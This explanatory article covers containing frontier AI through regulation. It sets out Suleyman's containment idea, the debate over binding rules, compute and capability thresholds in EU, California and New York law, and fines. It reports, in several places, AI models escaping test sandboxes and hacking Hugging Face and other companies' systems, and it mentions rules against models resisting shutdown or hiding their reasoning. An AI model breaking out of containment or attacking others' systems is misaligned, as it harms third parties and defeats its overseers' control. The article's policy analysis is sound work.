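# Containing AI through regulation: how strong governance structures are designed and what makes them effective

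## What it means to contain AI, and why some think it needs strong regulation

Containing artificial intelligence (AI) means using technical safeguards, institutions and law together to keep powerful AI systems under human and public control. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. General-purpose models can handle many unrelated tasks, from programming to medical questions. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train frontier models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments already have some control over airliners, medicines and nuclear material. Much of the debate about AI is over whether the same methods will work on a technology that is easier to copy and useful for almost everything.

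Engineers often use "contain" in a narrower sense, to mean isolating a model, usually in a closed test environment (a "sandbox") with no route to outside machines. That kind of containment appears to have failed in 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the model alleged to have broken out was running in an American data centre for an American company. Isolation is one tool of containment in the wide sense, which also covers who may inspect the test environment beforehand, who hears about a breach, and who can order the tests to stop.

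### Suleyman's idea of containment

The wide sense of containment comes mostly from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Containment is the central term of *The Coming Wave*, his book with Michael Bhaskar. In an excerpt from the book, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) defines it as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" that hold a technology in check at every level. A sealed box is the extreme case, suited to rogue malware or a dangerous pathogen. For most purposes, he means guardrails strong enough that they could in theory stop a runaway catastrophe.

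In *Containment for AI*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Suleyman (2024) borrows the word "containment" from George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union, but drops most of Kennan's meaning. Suleyman is concerned with the balance of power between humans and their tools. He wants to keep the technology safe while people go on using it, though he also wants societies to be able to refuse it in extreme cases.

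The underlying worry is that technologies spread. Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe in the 1440s, and fifty years later there were about 1,000. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the automobile; a century later, the world had more than two billion combustion engines. *Technological Containment*, P2P Foundation's digest of the book, lists several attempts at resistance that did not last: efforts to hold back the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, and the Tokugawa shogunate's resistance to foreign technology in seventeenth-century Japan.

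Suleyman argues that law alone would fall short, partly because governments tend to write rules for the last wave of technology. Laws also don't stop determined criminals or accidents, reduce the financial rewards of getting ahead, or remove a state's fear that a rival will get there first. He cites China, which regulates civilian AI heavily but, according to Western defence and policy insiders, puts no meaningful barriers in the way of military use. He therefore proposes combining law with other measures. In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) go through its ten steps, which include a vast programme of safety research, audits, export controls to buy time, critics who take jobs building the technology, governments that develop AI themselves, and treaties.

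Law is still a large part of this scheme. In 2023 Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*. Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, whereas an ordinary safety law lets a company go ahead and punishes it later if something goes wrong. A company that needs a licence has to persuade the authority and bear the consequences of any delay.

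Alignment is the effort to give an AI system good aims, so that it does not set out to harm people. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes this from containment, which he describes as securing and controlling a system. He says that people will have to keep both aligning and containing a system forever if it keeps improving itself. In January 2026 he argued that the industry was confusing the two. He wrote on the social network X that containment has to come first, or alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely" (quoted in the news story *Microsoft AI CEO*). Nobody can yet determine a model's aims from its internals with confidence, so a developer needs safeguards that hold even if the aims turn out to be bad.

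The order is less clear in practice. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) describes Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. A model obeys such rules because of its training, so they are a form of alignment. A power switch in the data centre is containment, but it works only as long as the model cannot get around the people who control it. Suleyman himself now treats alignment as a condition of building AI at all. "If we can't align it, we should not build it," he said in an interview reported in International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible, although he too wants to slow it down.

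### What makes a technology containable

Suleyman offers nine questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain. Five are the most useful for telling technologies apart: whether the technology has one use or many, whether its price and complexity are falling, whether safe alternatives exist, whether it gives a state a large strategic advantage, and whether scarce materials, machines or skills limit who can make it. The table applies these five to four technologies that Suleyman uses as examples, though he does not go through the full list for any of them.

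| | Range of uses | Cost and complexity | Safe alternatives | Strategic advantage | Physical bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | One | Still very high | No weapon with the same deterrent effect | Very large | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| CFCs (ozone-destroying chemicals) | A few, such as refrigeration and aerosols | Low | Yes, and cheaper | Almost none | A limited number of chemical producers |
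| Passenger aircraft | One, transport | High | Rail and sea on some routes | Small | Very few manufacturers |
| Frontier AI | Almost unlimited | Rising for the newest models, falling fast for any given ability | Narrow systems, for some tasks | Very large | Advanced chips and large data centres |

Regulation succeeded in containing CFCs. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, industry had substitutes to sell, and military leaders did not see giving up a refrigerant as a military risk.

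Nuclear weapons have one purpose and remain extremely hard to make, and international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear material. Several states have still built them because the advantage is so great. Suleyman calls them at best a partial and uneasy exception to the rule that technologies spread, and cites the thousands of warheads still deployed and a long record of accidents and close calls.

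Airliners are the more encouraging precedent for a regulator because they show that a technology can be contained, in Suleyman's sense, and still be widely used. He told Axios that aircraft had become "unbelievably safe" through "an extremely strict licensing regime". Licensing worked so well there partly because crashes are public, investigators can recover the wreckage, and designs change slowly once the authority has approved them. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, may replace its best model within months. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and nobody can recall those once other people have copied them.

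Frontier AI's wide range of uses and the strategic advantage it offers make it harder to contain. Cost helps in one respect, because the newest models need ever more computing power, which keeps the number of frontier developers small, but the price of matching last year's model drops quickly. The most favourable factor for regulators is the bottleneck in chips, which are physical objects that few factories can make. Suleyman rests much of his hope on this, telling Axios that these technologies "are grounded in chips", but he writes in his own excerpt that such constraints help in the near term, which limits the argument.

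The answers to the remaining four questions mostly make AI look harder to contain. The questions are whether a technology is moving from atoms to bits, whether a small actor can use it to do outsized damage, whether it can act without oversight, and whether it favours attack over defence. Suleyman does not explain how to weigh the answers against one another, so the list serves as a set of prompts and cannot produce a score. Some of the answers depend on design. Developers can build narrower systems and keep a person in the loop, and Suleyman recommends both.

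### The case for binding rules

People who argue that voluntary good conduct will not be enough often point to four features of frontier AI. One is that it can harm third parties. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can cancel the subscription, but Hugging Face was the target of another company's models, and no choice of product would have protected it. When the person harmed is outside the transaction, neither the price nor the contract reflects the harm, so the company takes more risk than it would if it bore all the harm itself.

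Another problem is hidden information, since outsiders know only what a developer tells them about how its models behaved in testing. Months of public argument have done little to change this. Chatham House observed that after the Hugging Face attack, neither company had offered more than a few details beyond its first blog post. In September 2026, Suleyman called for laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. Herrera (2026), in *'Now's the time' for top labs to coordinate on safety*, reports the obstacles Suleyman listed: finding a neutral party, defining its access, fixing a start date, and settling the details with regulators. A voluntary scheme is also weak because the company with the most to hide has the most reason to stay out of it, whereas a legal duty would cover that company too.

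The argument from irreversible outcomes is more contested. Societies usually regulate a technology after it has caused harm. Cars came before seat-belt laws, and many people died because of the delay, but the problem could still be corrected. Some AI researchers expect no such chance with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks it could arrive within two to three years. In Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview with him, Irving grants that the companies' alignment plans might work but finds no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, goes further and wants governments to ban such systems now instead of waiting for another warning shot. How much weight this argument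 deserves depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and nobody can reliably measure that. Publishing the weights of a less capable model is also irreversible, since later rules cannot recall the model if it turns out to have a dangerous ability.

The race among AI developers best explains why companies might want rules imposed on themselves. In 2025, Suleyman described it as a collective action problem in which developers of less safe models may be able to move faster and operate more freely. The Week's *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence ‘aligned to human values’ in shift from OpenAI* also reports a risk to Microsoft's approach, which is that safer models could cost more or be less efficient than rivals with fewer safeguards.

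In a hypothetical example, two companies, A and B, compete for $12 billion in profits. If both release at the same speed, each earns $6 billion. If only one skips safety testing and releases early, it earns $10 billion and leaves $2 billion for the other. Skipping testing also makes accidents more likely. On average, each company that skips testing loses $2 billion through its own accidents, costs its rival $1 billion because the public trusts the whole industry less, and costs people outside the industry $4 billion.

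| No rule | B tests carefully | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 8 |
| **A races** | A 8, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

In the table, if B is careful, A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by racing. If B races, A earns 1 by being careful and 3 by racing. A therefore earns 2 more by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and earn 3 each, although both would have preferred the 6 they would have earned if both had been careful. Outsiders lose 8. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or badly led.

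Now a government requires the tests and fines companies 6 for skipping them. Inspectors catch half of all violations, so the expected fine for racing is 3.

| Enforced rule | B tests carefully | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 5 |
| **A races** | A 5, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B is careful, A now earns 6 by being careful and 5 by racing. If B races, A earns 1 by being careful and 0 by racing. Each company therefore does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both earn 6 and neither pays a fine.

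The result depends on enforcement. If inspectors catch only one violation in five, the expected penalty falls to 1.2, less than the 2 gained by racing, and both companies race again under the same statute. The result also depends on the rule binding both companies. If it binds A while B operates from a country that ignores it, A tests carefully and earns 1 while B earns 8. A earned 3 with no rule, so it has good reason to lobby against a one-sided law, even if it would welcome one that bound everyone.

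Two AI companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain an agreement to be careful without a regulator, but each must be able to see whether the other is keeping it. Competition law is another obstacle. Herrera notes that AI executives have said any joint slowdown would need the government's consent to avoid breaching US antitrust rules. This is part of the appeal of a public body with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

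### The case against restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the best-known reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to rebuild them around it. AI models may improve quickly in the laboratory, but they affect the world only as people and organisations put them to use, and existing safety rules and caution slow that down in high-stakes settings. On this view, society has time to notice problems and correct them.

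They then argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that try to keep powerful models in few hands. The knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so a government would need ever more intrusive measures to keep models from spreading. If it succeeded, a few companies might supply the models on which everything else runs, and a single flaw or break-in could then hurt everyone at once. A model also can't reliably distinguish good uses from bad. The same request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a fraudster, so the email filter is a better place to catch the fraud.

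Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to build society's resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover from it. This would take stronger cyber defences, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and more technical expertise in government. They prefer these measures because resilience helps whether or not the pessimists are right, while drastic restrictions could do great damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They do not oppose regulation as such, but they want most of it to apply sector by sector, where AI is used.

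They also doubt that racing is always the better choice. In self-driving cars, Uber and Cruise gave up their programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept growing. In the payoff table, racing stops being the better choice once a company's own expected loss from accidents rises above 4, which will happen in a market that penalises carelessness heavily enough. It is unclear whether frontier AI is such a market, because a fraud or a break-in can be much harder to trace to the model that helped with it than a robotaxi accident is to trace to the car's owner.

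Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggested that AI is arguably an incremental step in the decades-long growth of mathematics and data in modern life, and that humans usually do central work behind the most striking examples of autonomy. The second claim holds up poorly now that AI agents break into other companies' systems. A speaker on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast argued that spreading a dangerous capability can deter its use, since the only time anyone dropped atomic bombs was when one country had a monopoly on them. But deterrence requires an attacker who can be found and who has something to lose, and an anonymous criminal with a copied model may not meet either condition.

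The resilience argument is strongest for harms that are numerous but modest in size, such as fraud, where defenders learn from each attack. It is weaker for a single event that leaves no chance to recover. The Hugging Face incident raises another problem for the argument, which relies on slow adoption to provide time for correction. In that incident, the developer was running the model itself, so the harm did not depend on a slow-moving institution, such as a hospital or bank, adopting it first.

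The case for regulation should also account for lost benefits. A diagnostic system from Suleyman's company solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. A licensing authority that delayed such a tool for a year might cause deaths that it would never hear about, because patients do not file complaints about missing a treatment that does not yet exist. Suleyman argues that narrow medical systems pose less severe containment problems, so a rule for frontier models could exempt them. But general-purpose models are attractive because one system serves many fields, and a rule that delays the model would delay its use in all of them.

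Another objection is that a government could use the power to license AI to reward friends or to keep the strongest systems for itself. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes the book's concession that "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia". Leaving AI to the companies does not solve the problem, since whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold enormous power, as a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking remarked. In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Gardels sees the opposite problem, that digital technology spreads power so widely that it weakens the authority of the institutions that would have to control it. He concludes that repairing democratic institutions must come first.

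Even under an honest government, a regulator can be steered toward the interests of the industry it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because the regulator may depend on the companies for information and staff. Large incumbents also often like costly rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The payoff example raises this concern, because a rule that rescues two companies from a race also secures their profits. When the large developers began to discuss a slowdown in 2026, the notes to The Verge's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real* linked to an article about whether it was a safety pact or a cartel. Hassabis's watchdog raises the same concern because it would get its funding from the industry.

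Mitcham and Fuchs find something "deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of Suleyman's proposals, and they say professional historians of technology would call his picture of successive waves simplistic. Their main target is his "Apollo program" for AI safety. They argue that landing on the Moon was a daunting problem with a clear goal, while making AI safe across the world is closer to ending poverty, where people disagree about what the problem is and no test shows when it has been solved. They doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development everywhere, and they wonder whether Suleyman suffers from the "pessimism aversion" he diagnoses in others. Sceptics in Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* ask whether a company's safety pledges can survive competitive pressure.

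Mitcham and Fuchs also question the book's frequent claims about what "we" must do, because "we" shifts between the authors, AI researchers, the West and all of humanity. Suleyman admits that no functional "we" exists and proposes to build one. In practice, the closest thing available is the multi-stakeholder body, an organisation or process in which companies, governments, researchers and civil society advise or decide together. Such a body can bring in knowledge that officials lack and give people outside the industry a say, but it also lets companies influence the rules that apply to them.

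## Deciding which models, companies and activities to cover

The people who write AI rules have to decide whom the rules will cover. If the definition is too broad, start-ups and universities have to follow procedures meant for companies like OpenAI, and a small regulator runs out of time. A definition that is too narrow misses the systems that cause harm. Lawmakers can define coverage by the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, the developer's size, or the developer's activity (training the model, using it internally or releasing it). Most laws so far combine two or more of these criteria.

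### Training compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training took more than a set number of them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three advantages: compute closely tracks ability for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to define and measure, and a high threshold automatically spares small developers, because training at that scale costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but often learns what the model can do only after training, or even after release.

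The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and so needs extra safety work. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training begins. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this and cannot rely on the safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

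California set its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model in SB 53 as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law also has a revenue test. Its full transparency duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year, while smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act originally measured large developers by their spending on compute, but amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

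| | Compute test | Revenue test for the full duties | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, open to challenge | None | The Commission, without a new law |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state office starting in 2028 |

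### Working out which side of the line a model falls on

For a standard language model, two numbers give a good estimate of training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to run one token through the model, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is twelve times the EU threshold and 20 per cent over the American one.

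The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. Here that allows a range of 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above the EU threshold but straddles California's. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion for each token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold and far below California's.

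The formula also omits later training. For a dense model with 750 billion parameters, trained on the same 20 trillion tokens, it gives 9 × 10^25, just under California's threshold. Developers then usually improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that training after the initial run took 10 to 20 per cent of total compute, a share that many observers expected to grow. At 20 per cent, the total comes to about 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so the law would cover this model even though the formula's result is below the threshold.

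Regulators also have to decide what compute counts toward a threshold. The Commission includes compute used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discarded, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model keeps learning after release, or if a covered model produces a design that lets its successor be trained with far less compute. Jurisdictions could answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to choose its accounting method carefully.

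None of these thresholds counts the computation a model uses to answer a question. That matters because OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better at many tasks when given more time, and other developers soon copied the approach. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Hundreds of small models working together could also be dangerous without any of them crossing a threshold. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators had been able to predict roughly what a new model could do from the resources used in its initial training. They lose much of that foresight if improvements come from other sources.

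A fixed threshold also catches more models each year as computing gets cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission had, however, listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). California's lawmakers deliberately made updating harder. To meet opponents' concerns, they replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with an annual report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. This gives companies predictability, but the definition can change only as quickly as the legislature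 can amend the law.

### Measured capability and the classified US test

The more direct approach is to cover models that can do dangerous things. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, define such models and keep the definition current. But test results come only after the developer has a model that could escape or be stolen. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. Outside testers would reduce that problem, provided they have access to the model.

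Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, covers AI models based on their capabilities, without regard to compute or revenue. As background, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview in April, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells security and economic agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, designates the models after consulting other officials.

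A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it; an earlier draft allowed up to 90. All of this is voluntary, and the order states it does not authorise any licensing requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the agencies had until 1 August to settle the definition.

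If such a test were published, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its hacking ability. Publication would also help attackers by showing them which tasks most worry the NSA. But when the test is secret, companies cannot plan around the threshold, and outsiders cannot check that the agency treats companies alike. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

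California's law takes the opposite approach. When the state reviews its definitions, it must prefer ones that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A developer can apply a compute threshold before training, but outsiders seldom know how much compute it used. One compromise could be to publish the abilities being tested and the level that counts as dangerous but keep the tasks secret, much as examination boards do. Secrecy does fairly little harm while the scheme is voluntary, but it would be much harder to defend if Congress attached binding duties to the designation. The test is also narrow enough to miss a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping to design a pathogen.

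### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should target companies instead of trying to classify models. They would regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development in a year, and give $1 billion as an illustration. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. US law therefore regulates many financial firms as whole companies. Approving products one at a time makes more sense for drugs, which change little after they leave the factory.

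Regulating whole companies would cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. One of its models might be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with another. The regulator also wouldn't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. It could require the company to report regularly on any new abilities it has found, and to give notice of major decisions between reports.

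Companies might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few companies. SB 53 addresses the same problem by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. But because it measures revenue, a start-up that has raised billions and trained a frontier model but not yet sold anything avoids the heavier duties. A spending test would cover that start-up, but it would also cover a company that spends heavily on mediocre models.

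The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer, though they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own. California's legislature likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law. A different kind of regulator would face the same difficulty. A proposal in Lawfare for an industry body with legally binding rules would cover all frontier developers, so someone would still have to define that term.

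### Training, internal use and release

A law must also specify when its duties begin. Belfield would start them before training, with notice to the government and later a risk assessment, because people could steal a dangerous model before its developer released it. The drawback is that officials would be judging a system that does not exist yet.

Duties that apply only when a developer supplies a model to others are easier to administer, but they leave out what developers do with their own models. They would miss an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI was running the models itself. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it. The EU's rules apply to models on the EU market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to internal use that is essential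 to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company keeps purely for its own research could still fall outside the rules, because the EU AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor would apply most of the rules at the point where people use AI. That suits a hospital or a bank, which knows its own risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users can rarely detect flaws that a model acquired in training, and that such rules can become too broad. They argue that one Texas bill might have required an employer to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

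### Open weights and distillation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can alter it. The EU exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so the original developer remains responsible. Someone who modifies the model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the trillion-parameter model above, that threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it will normally fall outside these rules. SB 53 has a similar gap because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

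Distillation creates a gap in coverage even when the weights stay private. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which passes on much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost. The Commission's guidelines count the computing used to generate the answers, if the answers are not public, but not the computing used to train the stronger model.

Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, including 100 billion tokens of answers generated by the trillion-parameter model. Training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the answers takes about 2 × 10^23 more, for a total of roughly a third of the EU threshold and 3 per cent of California's. This total excludes the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the stronger model, even though that training made its answers worth copying.

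New York tried to close this gap, but its final law leaves it open. An early version of the New York State Senate's bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The act as first signed covered such models only if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no distillation clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor had found the original not specific enough and that the amendments brought it into line with California's law.

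A clause on distillation is hard to write well. Developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, so a law that covered every distilled model would cover a lot of ordinary work. It would also have to rely on developers to admit whose answers they had used. The Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold avoids that problem, because it depends on what the model can do or how widely it is used. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and by then its weights may already be public.

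## Choosing the powers: disclosure, fines, liability, licences and bans

After deciding which developers a law covers, lawmakers have to decide what powers to give the people who enforce it. The mildest is to make developers publish what they are doing. Stronger laws add fines, liability for harm, approval before release, limits on the pace of development or, at the strictest, a ban. Stronger powers can prevent harm that disclosure alone would only reveal, but they also do more damage when officials misjudge a model.

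### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly by requiring disclosure. A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what results it would treat as cause for concern and how it protects its models' weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

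New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models. The developer picks its own danger thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, making false statements or missing a deadline. A company could publish an alarming test result, release the model anyway and still comply, provided its framework allowed the release. In September 2026, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told the Senate that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding standards, and that government, not companies, should write them.

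The definition of an incident also matters. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside that clause. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft from June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm, which would bring in near misses. Aviation regulators learn much of what they know from near misses, because they are far more common than crashes.

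Disclosure is still useful because it costs companies and regulators little and turns a voluntary promise into one that a prosecutor can enforce. It also helps lawmakers, who have to act on AI before they have much evidence about it. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this problem in 2024 when he vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047. According to the legislative committee report *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), SB 1047 would have required safeguards and outside audits before release, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 collects evidence that lawmakers could use to write a later law of that kind.

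### Supervision, fines and market restriction

The EU AI Act goes further by regulating what developers do about a risk as well as what they say about it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice or by convincing the European Commission that another method is good enough.

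The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer and test its model, including by accessing the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or make the developer withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model.

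The Commission usually uses these powers after release, because a developer doesn't need permission to put a model on the market. It has to find the problem and build a case while people are already using the model. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it doesn't affect copies of published weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic will probably provide the first test of these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models.

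The cases may depend on whether the tests took place before or after the model's release. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission can respond that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That argument is stronger if the model was already on the EU market when the agent escaped. If the model was still an unreleased prototype, the Commission would have to show that the duty applies before release, and losing on that point would leave a large gap in the Act.

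### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it gains by breaking the rule. For a sense of scale, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune, or about $185 million a day.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
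| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, on turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU AI Act, on turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

The table has two rows for the EU because the Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's turnover at the latest quarterly rate is $68 billion a year. In the same quarter of 2025 it was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year. For a company growing this fast, the maximum fine can therefore be a small fraction of 3 per cent of turnover at the current rate. If the Commission uses the financial year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, a slower investigation would raise the maximum.

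Suppose the company could release a model 30 days early by skipping safety tests. If the model raised its revenue by 10 per cent and half of the extra revenue were profit, the company would gain 30 × $185 million × 0.10 × 0.5, or about $277 million. With a maximum fine of $2.04 billion, it would lose money on average if the chance of receiving the full fine were above 14 per cent. With a maximum of $168 million, it would still gain $109 million even if the fine were certain. California's attorney general would have to prove more than 270 separate violations to offset the gain.

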